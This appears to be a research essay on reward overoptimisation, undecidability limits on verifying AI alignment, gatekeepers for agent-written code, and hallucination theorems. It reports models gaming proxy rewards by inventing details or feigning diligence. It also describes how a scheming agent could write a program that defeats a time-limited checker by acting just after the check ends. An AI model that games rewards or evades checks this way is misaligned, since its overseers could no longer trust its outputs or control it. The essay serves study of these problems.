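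Here is a simple case. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and worth 1, and the other half are bad and worth 0. The reward model adds a normally distributed error that averages zero for both kinds, but its standard deviation is 1 for good answers and 2 for bad ones. We then keep only the answers above some minimum score:

| Minimum score | Share of kept answers that are good |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
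| 1 | 62% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 6% |

Mild selection helps. Strong selection does harm, because the highest scores come mostly from the answers with larger errors.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed and largest for answers with low true value, a large enough N gives worse results than picking at random. If the errors are independent of true value and true value is bounded, normally distributed errors never cause a decline, errors with slightly heavier tails make quality plateau, and heavy-tailed errors eventually return quality to its starting average.

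They then tested real reward models on sets of 32 answers per prompt, across five kinds of task with checkable answers. Failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is encouraging for modest amounts of selection. But a set of 32 answers contains little information about the top 1 in 1,000, and Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set can rule out a decline at larger N.

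*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) shows that if true value and error are jointly normal, optimising the proxy raises true value as long as true value varies more than the error, even if the two are correlated. In one of the paper's heavy-tailed examples, though, true value falls towards zero faster when the tail is lighter. Tail thickness is therefore not a reliable measure of danger unless we also know how error relates to true value.

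A reward can fail even when it has no tail. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a model with three possible answers. A good one and a mediocre one each have a starting probability of 49%, and a bad one has 2%. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their measured rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. If we add a KL penalty to this example, the best policy has an average true value of about 0.85 when β = 0.02, up from 0.74 at the start. When β = 0.005, the average falls to about 0.55, because the bad answer's small advantage in measured reward outweighs the penalty for giving it.

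### What overoptimised models learn

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a trained model's gain in reward is real. They trained Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against reward models of similar size, with a KL penalty. To estimate quality, they averaged the scores of two larger reward models. The unbacked share of the gain is

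1 − (gain in quality)/(gain in proxy reward),

with both gains in standard deviations.

After 600 training steps, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the pair of models. Quality rose, then levelled off or declined slightly. In one run described in detail, nearly all of the later increase in reward was unbacked.

They also asked the models about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws, novels and companies:

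| Model | Reward model | Invented details, before training | Invented details, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 83% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 83% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 95% | 30% |

The models already made things up most of the time before this training, so the figures of 97% and 100% do not measure the effect of this training alone. The models trained on the Llama reward model left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually by explaining how to look up the answer, so they were not more honest in any useful sense. Neither reward model could check facts. Training produced confident details with the Qwen reward model and a show of diligence with the Llama one, because those answers scored higher.

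The sizes of these errors show why the KL penalty did so little. Before training, the Qwen reward model scored answers with invented details at least 0.46 standard deviations above answers that honestly admitted uncertainty. Raising the rate of invention on such questions from 83% to 97% therefore adds about 0.06 to the average reward. This change can increase the KL divergence by as little as 0.1 nats, which is a penalty of only 0.0005 at the study's β of 0.005. A moderate error is enough if the reward model makes it on a whole class of common answers. The model can learn to invent details as a habit, without being reward-seeking.

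Wang and colleagues didn't measure the tails of their reward models, but their results look very different from catastrophic Goodhart. That theorem describes policies that barely move from the starting model and gain nothing, whereas their policies moved 112 to 261 nats and did improve, while also learning to mislead users. The models are small, and the larger reward models used as a proxy for quality may have blind spots, although separate judge models agreed with them on about 86% of pairs.

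Other recent experiments found similar gaps between reward and performance. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that answered questions about charts received rewards only for the format of its answers. Its reward rose 4.7-fold, but its accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% early in training while its reward rose. The logged KL divergence was only 0.007, but this is probably an average over tokens, because a divergence of 0.007 nats over whole answers can change the expected accuracy of sampled answers by at most 6 percentage points. If it is an average, the model had moved much further than 0.007 suggests, and the result may not be an example of the catastrophic theorem.

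Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards works as well as it does. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They derived a link between a reward model's accuracy and how flat the reward is around the trained model's parameters, and found that steering training towards flatter regions worked better than a KL penalty.

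Better reward models also help. With best-of-64 selection, Wang and colleagues found that the unbacked share fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000. They also tried auditing a random 20% of answers during training, replacing the proxy score with the quality score and penalising the model for unbacked reward. This reduced the unbacked share from 41% to 11% for the Qwen model and its Qwen reward model. But such audits require a trustworthy measure of quality, and developers use a proxy mainly because applying such a measure to every answer is impractical.

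## Undecidability results and the checking of actual networks

A developer who doesn't trust the reward could instead try to check the finished model. According to several impossibility results, no procedure can do this for every AI system. These results build on the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this question correctly in all cases.

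### From halting to alignment

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. We can then write a program D that takes the code of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. D runs forever if H's output is that the program would stop, and stops if H's output is that it would run forever. When D receives its own code, it does the opposite of what H outputs, so H is wrong about this case and can't exist.

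Rice's theorem extends this to any property that depends only on a program's behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for all programs, which ones have such a property.

No program can decide, for every program, whether it is aligned. Suppose such a checker existed, and suppose a program that runs forever without doing anything counts as aligned. Let B be a misaligned program. For any program M and input i, we can write a new program that first runs M on i, with no effect on the outside world, and then behaves like B. If M halts on i, the new program is misaligned. If M never halts, the new program never does anything, so it is aligned. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is undecidable. If doing nothing counts as misaligned, the same argument works with an aligned program in place of B.

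*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that runs an arbitrary calculation and then harms people. From this example, it infers that nobody can compute a strategy that blocks a superintelligent machine exactly when it would do harm. The argument was published in a journal in 2021.

Going from arbitrary programs to a superintelligent machine requires a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program and that its language includes an operation that harms people. These assumptions are enough if the machine carries out whatever program it receives, including the harmful operation. But a machine could simulate any program internally and have safeguards that always stop it from using the harmful operation.

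*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* also draws a broad conclusion from the halting problem, that sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. But a system that is unpredictable in one respect can still be completely predictable in another. Nobody can foresee all the moves of a strong chess program, but a simple check on each move guarantees that they are all legal.

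### What the proofs assume

The proofs rule out a checker only if it has to meet all of these conditions:

- It must handle every possible program.
- The programs have no limit on their memory or running time, and their inputs can be of any length.
- It must always answer yes or no.
- It must never be wrong.

Dropping any one of these conditions can make a checker possible. For example, a checker that may answer "don't know" could approve programs that contain no instruction for a forbidden action and give no verdict on the rest. Pérez-Acle (2026) mentions a commonly used checker of this type in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. It admits extensions to an operating system only if it can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe ones.

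Undecidability means that no single method gives the right verdict for every program in an infinite collection. For any one program, either a trivial checker that always outputs "aligned" or one that always outputs "misaligned" is right, and the difficulty is in knowing which. Undecidability therefore can't show that a particular program is impossible to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how hard such questions are. Among programs of a given size for a very simple kind of computer, a busy beaver is one that writes the most symbols before stopping. No method can identify the busy beavers of every size. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote their paper, nobody had managed to prove whether about 40 of the programs with five internal states stop. In 2024, an online collaboration settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem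 is undecidable.

### One finite network

A trained network is a single program. If its input has a maximum length, it performs a limited number of operations for each output token and always stops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that the alignment of such a network is decidable. If the input has L bits, we can run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge" program assess each output.

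Checking every input is infeasible for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A computer that had checked a billion billion inputs per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

A better method might check many inputs at once. If we fix which units in a ReLU network are active and which output 0, the network becomes linear, and standard methods can quickly determine whether any input breaks a simple rule. But n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

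Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether any input breaks such a rule is NP-complete. A violation is therefore easy to confirm once found, but a method that could quickly decide the question for every network would also quickly solve many other hard problems. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose one condition of a puzzle is "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", where each variable is 1 if true and 0 if false. A ReLU unit can compute

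y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃))),

which is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A puzzle with 50 conditions needs 50 units like this and an output that adds up their values. Some input makes the output 50 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Real inputs can take values between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues add units that force them close to one or the other.)

This worst-case result shows that some networks are probably very hard to check, but it builds those networks out of puzzles, which is not how training produces them. Katz and colleagues went on to verify properties of 45 trained networks, each with 300 ReLU units, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They proved, for example, that the networks always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. Their algorithm lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it searches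 for a violation of the property, then repairs them. It considers a unit's two cases separately only when it has to, and in their experiments it could ignore many of the units altogether. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which extends the method to a type of network often used for images, also notes that splitting into cases is often unnecessary.

Language models are much harder to verify than these networks, partly because they are bigger. The aircraft networks also receive only a few sensor readings, and a few inequalities define the rule to check, whereas nobody has inequalities that define a harmful answer. Verification is also harder in the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2026 proof that checking even simple properties of an idealised type of transformer can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

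### Agents with memory and long runs

A model that writes one answer of limited length is far from meeting the premises of the halting problem, but an agent can come much closer, as Melo and colleagues describe. A language model normally writes until it produces an end token, and developers cut it off if it takes too long. An agent program calls the model repeatedly. If the program also lets the model save files and run code, with no limit on the number of calls, the system's behaviour can depend on the result of practically any calculation.

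Pérez-Acle gives an example based on Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program goes through the even numbers and opens a safe if it finds an exception. It never opens the safe if the conjecture is true, but the conjecture was still unresolved when the paper came out in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps revealed no problem, as expected, because the conjecture holds for every even number anyone has checked.

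An agent's computer has finite memory, and a program that uses m bits can be in at most 2ᵐ states. If it receives no new input and hasn't misbehaved after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never misbehave. Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one, but the checker mainly needs a copy of the program's memory and a counter of about m bits. The main obstacle is time, because the check can take up to 2ᵐ steps, which is about 10³⁰¹ for a program with only 1,000 bits of memory. Treating an agent's memory as unlimited is therefore a harmless simplification in practice.

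Giving an agent a large memory doesn't make the other conditions true. Developers can still refuse to run programs they don't understand, or accept a small risk of error.

### Approving the programs that an agent writes

Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper can approve a program only if it has finite, machine-checkable evidence that the program never opens a safe. The theorem shows that no set of rules for checking this evidence lets the gatekeeper approve every program that never opens the safe without also approving some that do.

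For this rule, the gatekeeper can confirm a violation by running the program until it opens the safe, but no amount of watching proves that the safe will stay shut. For rules about keeping a secret or eventually answering every request, no rulebook lets the gatekeeper identify all the violations either.

The paper also constructs a safe program that a given rulebook doesn't approve. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook approves it, and takes an unsafe action if it finds any. A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't approve this one, so the search never ends and the program never takes the unsafe action. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence.

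A time limit makes the question decidable, but not quick to answer. If programs may run for T steps, a program can run the gatekeeper's checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any verdict reached well before T steps are up is then wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, each against a program written to defeat it. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was ever right. A checker that ran the program for half the time failed at every limit because the program opened the safe just after the checker had finished.

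Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. A checker that monitored each program for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones among the longest programs (24 instructions). For programs of that length, the miss rate fell to 2.9% with 16 steps and 0.2% with 32. With 128 steps, the checker caught every unsafe program of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

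That is right for random programs, but a capable agent doesn't write programs at random. An agent doing ordinary work has no reason to include a trap for the gatekeeper, but a scheming agent does, and it could write a program that waits until the test is over. How much the worst case matters therefore depends on what the agent is trying to do, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The theorem also leaves developers other options. They can run a program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden operation, or approve only programs of a simple, recognisable form. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can work without classifying every program, as long as some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. However, all these results treat the forbidden action as a specific operation in the code, and deciding which operations will harm people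 is a separate problem.

### Systems that are certain to stop

Melo and colleagues argue that, because of undecidability, AI systems should be built from parts with proven properties instead of being trained arbitrarily and checked later. They want every system to be guaranteed to stop, for example because a counter forces it into a final state. A judge program can then examine each output before it takes effect and replace any it rejects with a safe default.

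The advantage of this design is that the judge has to assess only the outputs that actually occur, not the outputs for all 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ inputs. But most of the difficulty shifts to defining the judge, which Melo and colleagues acknowledge is the main practical problem. They also acknowledge that a system that is certain to stop may still be misaligned. If the output is an action in the world, the judge also has to predict its consequences.

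They are less convincing when they suggest that guaranteeing a model stops makes its alignment practical to verify. They propose keeping the number of possibilities to around 2⁸⁰, which a computer could check in two weeks at a billion billion per second. But 2⁸⁰ is about four times the number of possible five-token prompts. A chatbot with a limit on the length of its answers always stops, yet nobody can check it on every possible prompt.

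They also propose a utility function with a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward. A trained agent would be guaranteed to stop only if it really maximised that function, which is the assumption that Maier and colleagues criticised. A counter outside the network, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

Großmann is more pessimistic and argues that alignment is "not solvable", citing undecidability, NP-completeness and evidence that monitoring and training fail in practice. Großmann concedes that the worst-case results "do not imply that every restricted system or alignment property is hard to verify", and that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. But Großmann claims that nobody can guarantee alignment in general across open-ended use.

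Großmann defends the focus on worst cases by pointing out that a guarantee has to cover rare cases, and that rare failures add up. If a system fails once in a million uses, a billion uses produce about 1,000 failures. This is a good reply to anyone who promises a guarantee. But the lack of a universal checker doesn't show that every AI system is misaligned, or that nobody could prove a useful property of a system designed for the purpose. Nor does it provide an estimate of how often a given system fails. "Not solvable" is therefore a misleading summary of what the theorems contribute.

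### The proof that hallucination is inevitable

Hallucination is an especially clear example of the gap between an impossibility theorem and a failure rate. The word usually means that a language model confidently states something false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) proved in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that every language model hallucinates, whatever its architecture or training data. They represent the truth as a function f that gives the one correct output for each input, and they count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one input.

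The proof lists all the models in some collection, at every stage of training, and all the possible questions. It then defines the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models, it could look like this:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
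| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| "Truth" | no | no | yes |

Each model is wrong about the question where its answer is in bold. To make every model wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose a truth for the nth question that differs from the answers of the first n models. The first model is then wrong about every question, the second about every question from the second onwards, and so on.

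The "truth" in this proof depends on the models' answers, not on facts about the world. The same argument would imply that every pocket calculator hallucinates, because some function disagrees with its output. Like the textbook no-free-lunch theorem, the result shows that every learner has a bad case, but not that this case will occur in practice.

Xu and colleagues also identify tasks that are too hard for models with limited computing time, such as listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100, the list has about 10³⁰ strings, so no computer could write it out. A chatbot that invents a book does so for a different reason, since declining to answer takes very little computation. Xu and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's abilities, and that it doesn't apply to models that get extra information from sources such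 as databases.

They nevertheless conclude that language models can't make safety-critical decisions automatically without external aids such as guardrails or human control. This doesn't follow, because a model could be wrong infinitely often in the theorem's sense and still make no mistakes on the decisions it actually faces. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats the theorem as having profound practical implications, including that developers should aim to reduce hallucination rather than eliminate it. That may be good advice, but the theorem is a poor reason for it.

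In reply, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. For example, suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first 30 questions correctly is wrong about infinitely many questions, but it errs only about once in a billion uses.

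Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with suitable training and enough good data, the probability of hallucination can be made as low as one likes. This is a good answer to the inevitability theorem, but it doesn't show that current models are close to such a low rate. Their proof assumes nothing about how the answers to different questions relate to each other, so the training data would have to cover nearly all the questions people are likely to ask.

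The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models make things up with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The first two rates below are among the lowest listed in the firm's *All evaluations* earlier in 2026. The other two come from its September report on the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

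| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.20 v2, with reasoning | 17% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra's predecessor | 92% |

Suppose two models each answer 1,800 of 3,000 questions correctly. If the first answers 17% of the remaining 1,200 wrongly and declines the rest, it gives 204 wrong answers and declines 996 questions. If the second answers 92% of them wrongly, it gives 1,104 wrong answers and declines 96. The inevitability theorem applies equally to both models, so it can't explain the difference.

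Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next, as they did with GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports a similar improvement at Google, where the rate fell 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor.

A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model knows much. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so Artificial Analysis scores accuracy separately. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this exception to their theorem, noting that a model that never answers will never hallucinate.
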